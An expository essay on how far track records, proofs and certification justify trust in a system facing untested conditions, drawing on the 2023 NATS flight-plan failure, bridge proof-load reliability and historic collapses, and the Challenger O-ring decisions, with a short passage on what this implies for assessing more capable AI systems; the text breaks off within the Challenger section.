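# Track records and certification as evidence that an AI system will behave well in untested conditions

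## What a good record and a certificate each claim

People who have to decide whether a complex system is safe mostly rely on its track record and on assurance given in advance. A track record is the system's observed performance in use or in representative testing, with the amount of exposure stated. Assurance may be a mathematical proof or an authority's finding that the system meets a standard. Both are harder to use in a boundary condition, a situation that is rare in or absent from the system's training, testing and use. Engineers faced this problem with bridges, rockets and aircraft long before artificial intelligence, but it is harder with AI because developers train these systems on examples and so have no full description of how they will respond to an unfamiliar input. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and three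 colleagues, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved.

A failure in British air traffic control shows the difficulty on a small scale, though it involved no AI. In September 2018, NATS, the company that controls en-route civil air traffic over the UK, began using a new program to translate flight plans. Over almost five years the program processed more than 15 million plans and caused no delays. On the morning of 28 August 2023 it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, could not process it, and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. All this took about twenty seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an outside panel. Staff then entered plans by hand at roughly 60 an hour, compared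 with the 800 an hour the program typically processed in a busy period, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people. Nobody was in danger, because the program was designed to stop when its output might be unreliable.

The trouble came from a duplicated waypoint name. Waypoints are the named map positions that describe a route in a flight plan, and the program had to find the one where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because the airline's original plan did not list them (a European system adds extra waypoints to the plan). Next it tried Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did list DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match and calculated that the flight would leave the UK well before entering it. NATS found that this could happen only if a plan combined six particular features. Earlier flights on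 the same service had caused no trouble, since the exact track varies from day to day.

iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* put the odds at one in 15 million. That number is just the track record written as a fraction. It is a fair summary of flight plans in general and a very bad estimate for this plan, on which the primary and the backup failed one after the other.

### Three kinds of evidence

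A track record usually produces a failure rate, which is the probability of a failure per hour, mile or demand under stated conditions of use. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is an example. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, distinguishes empirical from statistical evidence, which such numbers tend to blur. Empirical evidence is what people observed in particular scenarios, and it guarantees nothing about rare cases. Statistical evidence bounds the probability of failure, but the bound holds only under its assumptions and within the kind of data it modelled. Getting from the observations to the bound requires a premise about sampling, normally that future uses will come from the same mix as past ones.

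Formal verification does not rely on that premise. It proves that a model of the system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. A machine usually checks the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts testing, which samples a program's executions, with proof, which establishes the property for every execution the model admits. A proof therefore covers a flight plan that occurs once in five years as fully as one that occurs every morning.

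The catch is in the word "model". Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from the proof to the world as

$$(m,x \models \hat G)\;\wedge\;(u \models A)\;\Rightarrow\;(w,e \models G).$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ is the data and other materials from the design stage, and $\hat G$ is the property proved about them. The real system is $w$, its environment is $e$, and $G$ is the property people actually want. The assumption $A$ links the model to reality and concerns $m$, $x$, $w$ and $e$ together, written as $u$. One example is "no distribution shift", the assumption that the system will observe the same kind of data as its designers used. If $A$ is false, the system may still behave well, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

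Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions like those in $A$ from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that researchers seldom state their assumptions about neural components explicitly and often leave those about sensing and perception underspecified. These parts of a system are the most exposed to an unfamiliar scene. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of a robotic arm for grasping space debris. Some of the arm's requirements looked satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical rig then exposed gaps.

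The specification can also be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean tests a proof against the formal problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement captures what practitioners mean. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses Lean to search for algorithms, acknowledges this limitation. The flight-plan case had a similar problem. NATS had written a guide to the route logic that covered the condition that caused the failure, but the manufacturer missed that part when coding. Checking the code against the guide would have exposed the omission only if someone had first turned the guide's many steps into formal requirements, which NATS had not fully done.

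The claim to be proved about a learned system usually has a standard form. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it for neural-network controllers as the claim that, from every starting state in a given set and in a given environment, the controller produces only behaviour that satisfies the specification. A proved guarantee about a system's output over a stated set of inputs is a certificate in the mathematical sense. Richer specifications tend to limit the method to smaller systems or require stronger assumptions about the environment.

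ISO, the international standards body, defines certification in *Conformity assessment* as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Unlike a mathematical certificate, this assurance does not require a proof. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard vocabulary, which adds that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

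Aircraft certification is the most familiar example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, its approval of a design, after examining the design and completing tests and inspections. The FAA must find that the product meets the applicable airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any shortfall and provide an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft, it must also find no feature that makes the design unsafe for its category. These findings require expert judgement as well as routine checks. The approval is also limited, since the section headed *Type certificate* makes the operating limitations part of the certificate. Engineers who work on autonomous systems use a similar concept, the operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions in which an operator may run the system. A driverless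 car's operating domain might include freeways and exclude snow, but someone has to decide whether it includes a freeway with half its lanes closed for construction.

In practice, people combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The argument connects a test result or a proof to the claim, so it is the place to look for the assumption $A$. Lee and colleagues think the classical form fits AI poorly. It presupposes a fixed design with known hazards, but developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training, and an outside supplier may update the model without telling the organisation that relies on it.

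### Why an average hides a boundary

Suppose that some condition makes up one part in 100,000 of a system's use, and that the system always fails there and never fails anywhere else. It still succeeds 99.999% of the time. A million uses will contain only about ten cases of the condition. In general, if the condition's share of use is $p$, the overall failure rate is

$$r = (1-p)\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,r_{\text{boundary}},$$

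and when $p$ is tiny, $r$ says almost nothing about $r_{\text{boundary}}$.

A record with no failures is stronger evidence, but it is still limited evidence about a rare condition. Suppose a system has a million uses without a failure, ten of them in the rare condition. If it fails there one time in ten, it would still get through all ten cases with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Even with a failure rate of 26% in that condition, it would have about a 5% chance of ten successes. The million uses give a very precise estimate of ordinary performance, but only ten of them test the rare condition. A shorter record may not include the condition at all. At the same frequency, 10,000 uses would miss it about 90% of the time.

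The share $p$ can also change. If the condition grows from one use in 100,000 to one in 100, the failure rate of the system that always fails there rises from 0.001% to about 1%, even though the system itself hasn't changed. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those it was trained or tested on. For a learned system, the natural baseline is the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs it was trained on and their frequencies. *Robustness quantification* (2025), a paper on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), notes that practitioners often ignore shift by tacitly treating the training and test distributions as equal. It also accepts overall accuracy as good enough when the aim is to be right as often as possible. Where a single bad prediction could have very serious consequences, one needs to assess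 the reliability of each prediction, which an average doesn't measure.

How much a clean record should raise someone's confidence in a safety claim also depends on their prior confidence, the probability they gave the claim before counting the record. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a system handles some rare condition perfectly or always fails there, and is sure that it works everywhere else. The condition turns up once in ten million uses. A million clean uses are certain if the system is sound, but about 90% likely even if it is faulty, because the condition will probably never have come up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises her confidence that the system is sound from 50% to about 52.5%. If the condition turned up once in 100,000 uses, the same record would raise her confidence above 99.99%. Her confidence about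 the rarer condition still rests almost entirely on her prior, so the argument should be about the basis for that prior.

### When past success is a reason

An old philosophical problem lies behind the arithmetic. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic alone can't justify it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and an appeal to experience assumes the very resemblance in question. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out this dilemma. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman added another puzzle. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future time T and is green, or is not examined before T and is blue. Every green emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalizations imply different colors for emeralds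 first examined after T. Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) responds that no universal pattern of inference separates good inductions from bad ones, and that whether an induction is good depends on particular facts about its subject. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, it is safe to infer that all bismuth does, but the same form of inference is poor for samples of wax that melt at 91°C. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have uniform physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Even the rule about elements has exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in forms with different melting points.

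Chemists also learned the fact about elements by induction, so Hume's question arguably applies to that fact too. Norton thinks his account escapes this objection, which is open to dispute. Whether or not he is right, his account is useful in engineering because anyone who extends a record to a new case relies on some fact about what the old and new cases share, and that fact can be named and checked.

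The one-in-15-million figure was calculated without such a fact. Laplace's rule of succession, which Henderson explains with balls drawn from an urn, gives the probability of another success after $s$ successes in $N$ trials as $(s+1)/(N+2)$, if one starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After 15 million successes and no failures, the chance of failure next time is almost exactly one in 15 million. The calculation assumes that the order of the draws makes no difference, so it treats the next flight plan as another draw from the same urn. That may be reasonable for a plan about which one knows nothing else, but not once somebody points out that this plan has a DVL on either side of the UK. In this respect, "flight plans the program can handle" is more like wax than like bismuth. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophical paper, equates the reliability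 of a belief based on a model's output with the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations, but a boundary condition makes it unclear which set is relevant.

Three questions apply to any record or proof when a new condition comes up: what the evidence covered, what the new condition changed, and what justifies applying the evidence to it. For the flight-plan program, the evidence covered 15 million live plans and a test campaign that used large volumes of historic and simulated ones, but by NATS's own account the scenario that caused the failure had never come up in service. On 28 August the plan's format was valid and the software was the same as the day before. The change was in how a repeated name interacted with the search for an exit point. Very little justified applying the earlier evidence to this plan, because the program's excellent record was with the format the plans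 shared, and the failure did not depend on the format.

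## Old bridges: when surviving past loads proves strength

Bridge engineers openly rely on past performance and have written rules for when they may do so. They have little choice, because older bridges often lack drawings and many fail checks against current codes, even though they carry today's traffic every day. *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing*, a Delft doctoral thesis (de Vries, 2026), reports that about 60% of Dutch bridges and viaducts date from before 1975.

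ISO's *Bases for design of structures* (2010), the standard numbered ISO 13822, covers the assessment of existing structures. Clause 8 lets an engineer consider a structure safe because it has performed well, even if its builders followed an obsolete code or, where none applied, simply good practice. Five conditions apply:

- Careful inspection reveals no significant damage, distress or deterioration.
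- The engineer reviews the structural system, including how critical details transfer stress.
- The structure has performed well for long enough to have met extreme loads from use and the effects of its environment.
- Predicted deterioration, given the planned maintenance, leaves it durable enough.
- For a sufficiently long time nothing has changed that could significantly raise the loads or reduce durability, and nobody expects such a change.

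Only the third condition concerns the length of the record, which matters because extreme loads need time to occur. The others give reasons to think that the structure and its loads will stay as they were. An important change of use after the assessment invalidates the engineer's recommendations.

The clause excludes accidental actions, a category that includes earthquakes. A bridge that has stood for sixty years without an earthquake has not shown that it can survive one. A note relaxes the exclusion where detailed quantitative information is available, as it might be if instruments recorded a strong earthquake that the bridge survived. The standard also limits how far a calculation may overrule the record, by requiring the engineer to explain the discrepancy when the analysis shows insufficient safety but the structure shows no distress.

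### What one heavy load rules out

The mathematics behind this differs from the counting of successes that gave the flight-plan program its odds of one in 15 million. Suppose a bridge has a fixed strength $R$ that nobody knows exactly. An engineer describes her uncertainty with a probability density $f_R(r)$, and $F_R(r)$ is the probability that the strength lies below $r$. If the bridge then carries a load $L$, its strength must be at least $L$. Every lower value drops out, and the remaining values scale up so that their probabilities again add to one:

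$$f_R(r \mid \text{survived } L)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{f_R(r)}{1-F_R(L)} & r\ge L\\[2mm] 0 & r<L.\end{cases}$$

The probability that some heavier load $q$ will break the bridge becomes

$$\frac{F_R(q)-F_R(L)}{1-F_R(L)}.$$

Take a bridge whose strength the engineer puts at 60 tonnes, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. A 45-tonne truck is due to cross. The risk depends on the heaviest load that the bridge has already carried:

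| Heaviest load survived | Probability that the 45-tonne truck breaks the bridge |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| 30 tonnes | 6.6% |
| 40 tonnes | 4.5% |
| 44 tonnes | 1.3% |
| 45 tonnes or more | 0 |

The number of crossings doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation. A million trucks of 30 tonnes leave the risk at 6.6%, exactly where the first one left it, while a single truck of 44 tonnes removes most of it. (Real traffic is less tidy. Nobody weighs every truck, so a longer record does make it likelier that a very heavy one has crossed.)

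An engineer who can't wait for a heavy truck can apply a proof load, a deliberately heavy test load that shows a minimum strength if the bridge survives it. Surviving a 50-tonne test would show that the bridge can carry a 45-tonne truck, but the test would have a 16% chance of breaking the bridge. If the bridge passed and later lost 15% of its strength, the guaranteed minimum would fall from 50 tonnes to 42.5, and the 45-tonne truck would be a risk again.

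### Sixty years of traffic against one test

Structural engineers usually express a failure probability $P_f$ as a reliability index,

$$\beta=-\Phi^{-1}(P_f),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A higher $\beta$ means a safer structure, and the scale is steep. The 6.7% in the example corresponds to $\beta=1.5$, and $\beta=4$ to about one failure in 32,000. The thesis gives an annual $\beta$ of 4.0 as the level below which an existing Dutch highway bridge fails its assessment. New ones have to reach 4.7, or about one in 770,000.

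De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2023), in *Time-dependent reliability assessment of existing concrete bridges with varying knowledge levels*, analysed a hypothetical concrete slab bridge built in 1960 with a 10-metre span. They inferred its reinforcement from the standards of the time and considered only bending in the middle of the span. They expressed each load as the bending moment it causes there, in kilonewton-metres (kNm). Based on measurements from 2015, the heaviest traffic in an average year causes about 1,150 kNm.

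If one leaves out the terms for modelling error, the bridge's safety margin in a given year is

$$Z=c_R R-(G+c_Q Q),$$

and the bridge fails if $Z$ drops below zero. $R$ is the original strength, $G$ the effect of the bridge's own weight and other permanent loads, and $Q$ the effect of the year's heaviest traffic. The factor $c_R$ represents decay, at about 0.25% a year after the first twenty years. The factor $c_Q$ represents growing traffic and rises from 0.78 in 1960 to 1.02 in 2020. By 2020, then, the model bridge has lost about a tenth of its strength while the traffic effect has grown by about 30%.

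The researchers calculated the failure probability for each year on the condition that the bridge had stood until then. If $P_i$ is the probability of a failure at any time up to the end of year $i$, this is

$$\frac{P_i-P_{i-1}}{1-P_{i-1}}.$$

With constant traffic and no decay, the bridge becomes more reliable every year, because a weak bridge would probably have failed by now. If traffic grows and the bridge decays, reliability eventually starts to fall, and $\beta$ drops below 4 around 2020. The researchers tuned the rates to produce that date, so the test loads needed to keep $\beta$ above 4 are more informative. A proof load of 1,800 kNm in 2020, over one and a half times the average yearly maximum, keeps $\beta$ above 4 for ten years. A second test at 2,000 kNm in 2030 keeps it there for another ten. Engineers could instead apply 2,000 kNm in 2020 and cover both decades, but with a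 greater risk of breaking the bridge during the test.

All this assumes that the engineers have a good idea of how the bridge was built. De Vries and colleagues repeated the calculation for engineers who know very little about its strength. Sixty years of survived traffic then brought $\beta$ only to about 2.5 just before 2020, an annual failure probability of roughly one in 160. They concluded that past traffic alone can't show enough reliability for a Dutch highway. The proof loads also had to rise, to 2,050 and 2,150 kNm. In the thesis, de Vries reworks this case with a somewhat different starting distribution and gets 2,000 and 2,100 kNm, with a probability of about 38% that the bridge fails during the first test. That probability is high mostly because the engineers know so little about the bridge, which may still be perfectly strong.

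Most of the evidence that ordinary traffic can provide about a bridge's strength comes early. De Vries found that the first year of service produces the largest gain in reliability. This fits the toy example, where repeating a load adds no evidence.

The proof load also makes the engineer's starting opinion matter less. In a simplified version without decay or traffic growth, the 2023 study tried four vague prior distributions for the strength and applied 1,800 kNm to each. The resulting values of $\beta$ ran from 3.95 to 4.29, or annual failure probabilities between about one in 26,000 and one in 110,000. These probabilities differ by only about a factor of four because the priors had disagreed most about very weak bridges, which the test ruled out. A proof load deliberately tests the worrying case, whereas the million clean uses in the previous section did little for the engineer because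 they hardly tested the rare condition she was worried about.

### Learning more from a load than survival

How a structure carries a load can also be evidence of its strength. ISO gives a simplified example of a timber beam that must carry about 100 kN in service. The tester applies only 50 kN, so survival proves very little. But the beam bends by just 9 mm, which shows that it is stiffer than average, and stiff timber tends to be strong. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between stiffness and strength, the calculated failure probability falls from 0.0028 to 0.00008. The test provides evidence about loads above 50 kN because the link between stiffness and strength in timber is known independently of the test.

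Measurements taken during a load test allow the same kind of reasoning about a bridge. In *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing*, De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues combined such measurements with laboratory results on similar structural elements. In two case studies, this justified test loads 20% and 25% lower. The reduction depends on how well the laboratory specimens represent the bridge. *Reliability updating for lateral failure of historic quay walls* describes a quay wall that survived an extreme load and moved less than 4 mm. Taking both facts into account raised its $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3.2, which cut the failure probability by a factor of about a hundred. Survival with visible damage would have been weaker evidence of strength, a point Richard Feynman made with the example of a cracked beam when he wrote about the space shuttle.

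Judging a whole bridge from a load test also requires inferring the strength of the parts that didn't carry the load from the parts that did. The thesis treats a bridge as a set of cross-sections, any of which can fail, and similar sections as members of one population with related strengths. In a calculation for a two-span slab bridge, a test load on the first span raised $\beta$ for bending at a section there from 2.7 to 4.8. At the mirror-image section on the other span, $\beta$ rose from 2.7 to 4.3, although the load never stood on it. At the section over the middle support, $\beta$ stayed at 2.6.

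Engineers can compensate for untested parts by testing the others with a heavier load. For a row of separate slabs, de Vries calculated that testing one section out of twenty requires a load 28% higher if the concern is bending, and 83% higher if it is shear, where one part of a slab slides past the next. Shear strength varies more from section to section, so testing one section provides weaker evidence about the others. If the parts differ too much, no increase in the test load is enough. *Bayesian structural reliability updating using a population track record* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder, 2024) pools experience across buildings with a shared floor detail. Pooling across structures has the same limit, so someone has to establish that the structures are alike in the respect that matters.

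### Bridges that failed in a new way

The Dee Bridge in Britain, which Henry Petroski describes in American Scientist (2004), is an early example of trusting a track record beyond the conditions it covered. Its builders made long spans by joining cast-iron beams end to end and adding wrought-iron ties. The Dee spans, at almost 100 feet, were the longest of this type. The inspector who passed the bridge in 1846 disliked the design. The engineering historian James Sutherland judged that the inspector approved it largely because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed in 1847, just after workers had added a load of gravel to the roadbed.

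The gravel at least affected a variable that engineers were watching, unlike the motion that destroyed the suspension bridge at the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State. That bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its span was 72 times as long as it was wide, while New York's George Washington Bridge had a ratio less than half as large. The deck was also much lighter, at under 6,000 pounds per foot compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, an article on structural failures, reports that investigators found the design in line with accepted practice. The deck failed because of how it moved in the wind. Parking trucks on it would have tested its strength under weight but not that motion, however heavy the trucks were.

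Engineers had once known about the danger. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier suspension bridges that wind had destroyed and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to his own. These worked so well that, by the 1900s, designers hardly thought about motion caused by wind. Over the following decades they left the stiffening out to save money and make bridges look slender. They were relying on the good record of stiffened bridges to justify bridges that lacked the stiffening responsible for it. There were warnings before Tacoma Narrows. Brady mentions small undulations on the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive oscillations on the Thousand Islands Bridge.

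The operators of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, closed it three days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed alarmingly from side to side. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footfalls. Footbridge designers had ignored this force, which had never caused trouble before. On this bridge, the force's frequency was close to the deck's natural swing frequency. In Petroski's account, once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The bridge reopened in February 2002 after engineers modified it.

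A new footbridge in Paris, the Passerelle Solferino, had swayed and closed on its opening day the year before. Its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to expose vibration problems. Unlike a test with a parked truck, this one was dynamic, but it still missed the swaying that closed the bridge. Here too, there had been earlier hints. Protesters made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975, and a crowd did the same to the Golden Gate Bridge at its fiftieth anniversary in 1987. American Scientist reports that footbridge designers generally dismissed such swaying on highway bridges as an anomaly.

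Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker found a common pattern in such cases in a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents. They singled out the Dee Bridge, the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows, and the steel box-girder bridges that failed around 1970. Each was of an accepted type with a good record. As Brady quotes them, they attributed the failures to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that was secondary in the early, smaller examples grew with scale until it determined whether the structure stood. Meanwhile, designers had forgotten the assumptions and limits of their methods.

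Galileo described a simple case of this in the seventeenth century. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, recalls his stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up after their makers scaled them up from smaller, successful ones. Doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight but the area of its cross-sections by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. The larger structure can therefore fail even though it has the same shape as a smaller one with an excellent record.

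The study does not show how often stretching a design leads to disaster, because its central cases are failures and finding that rate would also require counting the stretched designs that stood. Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures they studied came about thirty years apart, but offered this only as a point for discussion. Petroski extended the pattern and, in the early 1990s, thought cable-stayed bridges were the most likely to fail around 2000. They vibrated, and engineers fitted dampers, but none of the completed ones had collapsed by the time he wrote in 2004. He then argued that the two footbridges fitted the cycle instead. That looks like choosing the failure after the date, and the thirty-year pattern is weak evidence of anything, though the mechanism Sibly and Walker described doesn't depend on it.

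### What the load argument needs

These failures show that the calculation with the trucks rests on strong premises. It needs a known stress variable, a measurable quantity whose increase brings the system closer to failure. Weight is one for a beam in bending. If the beam holds 50 tonnes, it would have held 40 in the same place, so one test covers every lighter load there. Weight did not work this way at Tacoma Narrows, where a lightly loaded deck in a moderate wind was more dangerous than a heavily loaded one in still air.

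Small changes must also have small effects. Otherwise an engineer could not apply a test result to a truck standing a few centimetres from where the test truck stood, or to the same steel a year later, when it has corroded slightly. Much software lacks this property, since changing one character of the input can make a program take a different branch.

The engineer also has to understand the failure mechanism well enough to know that the test exercises it. The 2023 bridge calculation covers bending at mid-span but not shear near the supports, which would need its own assessment. Nobody can be certain that a list of failure mechanisms is complete, which is why ISO asks for a review of critical details and an inspection as well as a long record. For a familiar type of bridge in unchanged use, the list is old and many people have tried to add to it. For a much longer or lighter bridge, the list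 may omit the mechanism that would make it fail.

### The bridge in arguments about AI

Bridges have become a stock example in arguments about whether AI safety needs verification. In an online discussion among people who work on the problem, one participant imagined an engineer responsible for the safety of a bridge far larger than any other. An assistant has studied millions of existing bridges, including earlier record-breakers, and reports that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand. The participant argued that the engineer should refuse to build until someone has run simulations, because simulating a bridge involves very little uncertainty about the model, while extrapolating to a record-breaking structure involves a great deal. By analogy, the participant argued, a good record with today's AI systems could never give enough confidence about a much more capable one.

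The argument was a reply to someone who had called verification a means to an end. On that view, the probability that AI turns out well is what matters, and any evidence that raises it is worth having, even if it is not a guarantee.

History supports the bridge argument about extrapolation. The Dee Bridge inspector reasoned much as the imaginary assistant does. But the argument's confidence in simulation is harder to defend. Tacoma Narrows satisfied the accepted calculations of its day but collapsed, and the Millennium Bridge swayed even though its designers had powerful computers. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010), a blog review of Scheer's book of the same name, quotes him as finding hardly any modern structural failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. The usual cause was a possibility that nobody had included in the calculation, or recklessness. A simulation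 has little model uncertainty only about the mechanisms it includes, and engineers learned many of those from bridges that fell, so simulation itself depends on the track record.

The two sides also have different bridges in mind. Engineers accept past performance as evidence for an old bridge in its usual service, under the conditions in clause 8, and they require an explanation when a calculation contradicts it. For a record-breaking bridge, they would want the calculation, model tests and a search for whatever the calculation omits. An unmodified AI system that does the same work on the same kinds of input resembles the old bridge to some extent. A more capable successor, or the same system given wider powers, is closer to the record-breaking bridge and would need a new assessment under the standard's rule on changes of use.

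Even the old-bridge analogy is shaky for AI, because it is usually unclear what corresponds to weight. Developers can make test questions harder, tasks longer or attempts at manipulation more persistent, and these tests resemble proof loads. They are worth running because they target conditions where failures seem likely. But a system that solves a difficult problem can still fail on a simple one with unusual wording, whereas a beam that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40. The flight plan that stopped the NATS program in 2023 was no "heavier" than the 15 million before it, and tests using longer or busier flight plans could easily have missed the repeated waypoint name.

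The bridge analogy works better for some parts of an AI system than for others. For a driverless car's brakes, speed and vehicle weight are stress variables, so a car that can stop within 50 metres from 100 km/h with a full load can also do so from 80 km/h on the same road. The car's ability to recognise an unfamiliar object ahead has no comparable scale. A thousand successful stops from high speed, though strong evidence about the brakes, are therefore very little evidence that the software will apply them when such an object appears.

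## Challenger and Ariane 5: successful flights and conditions not yet flown

Rocket builders have far fewer flights to learn from than bridge engineers have crossings, so they often reuse parts and designs that worked on earlier rockets. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. All 24 previous shuttle flights had returned safely. Europe's Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Each rocket had met a condition outside the range of the earlier flights people were relying on.

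### Rubber seals in the cold

Workers assembled each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from four steel segments. At the field joints between segments, the rim of one slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the remaining gap, and putty shielded them from the burning propellant. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explained that gas pressure at ignition was meant to force the first ring into the gap. The same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap over about 600 milliseconds, so the ring had to spring back quickly enough to keep the gap sealed. A compressed ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F.

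Engineers had known about the bending since 1977. In a proof test that year, Thiokol, which made the boosters, filled a case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a running motor. The case passed, but instruments showed the joint opening, when the design analysis had predicted it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable, while Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems.

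The joint also came from a design with a good record. Thiokol had based the booster on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made, and a 1982 document justifying further flights cited Titan's history. George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, wrote in 1984 that Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. He still thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. On Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept much of the pressure off the ring, whereas the shuttle's rings bore most of it.

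Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, and NASA kept flying on the basis of that margin. Then, in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring also eroded, but it held.

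That flight was a warm one, at 75°F, so cold was not the only problem. Technicians checked that each joint would seal by pumping air between its two rings. They had raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures. The Presidential Commission found that the stronger check blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. This made erosion more common. The share of flights with damage at a nozzle joint rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 88% at the highest.

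### The flights left off the plot

The coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, had a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. A year later, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Robert Ebeling, one of the engineers, recalled that they were "way below our data base". Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and the Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision never knew of the original advice. At launch the air was 36°F (2°C), and the coldest part of the joint that failed was an estimated 28°F (−2°C), give or take 5°F.

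During the discussions that night, managers compared the temperatures of only those flights on which rings had suffered damage. These ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The picture changes once the undamaged flights go in:

| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with none recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

The managers had looked only at the middle column, where four cold flights and three warm ones suggest that temperature hardly matters. (One of the 17 lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them.) If temperature really made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights among the 23 inspected would include all four of the coldest is

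$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{23}{4}=\frac{35}{8855},$$

or about 1 in 250. The cold flights had also all had the strongest leak check on their field joints, which might explain some of the damage. But among the fifteen flights with that check, six of them damaged, the chance is still only about 1 in 90. One should discount these odds a little, since the comparison comes from people who already knew what to look for.

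Thiokol had fired test motors on the ground with joints at 40°F, 45°F and 49°F and found no damage, which was some evidence that the joints could tolerate cold. But the motors lay on their sides, and the commission criticised the test programme because it did not require engineers to set up test motors as they would be in flight. Neither the flights nor the firings reached 28°F. Engineers could not have calculated a failure probability at that temperature from the full plot, but it would have removed any reason to treat the warm flights as evidence about a launch in freezing conditions.

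### Feynman's cracked beam

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized officials for treating erosion as evidence of safety. On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

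Feynman imagined a bridge built to carry a certain load without its beams cracking. The designer may choose beams that could take three times that load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the material. If the expected load then crosses and a crack appears a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beams were designed not to crack at all.

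A safety factor compares the load a part is expected to bear with the load at which it stops behaving as designed. The officials instead compared a small amount of damage with a larger amount, in a part that was never supposed to be damaged. They needed to understand the erosion before they could rely on their ratio, because otherwise they had no reason to think the next flight would not erode a ring three times as deeply.

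They did have a mathematical model, but Feynman found that it rested on curve fitting. It assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent chosen to fit data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice as high as the fitted curve, so this scatter alone made erosion of twice the predicted depth unsurprising.

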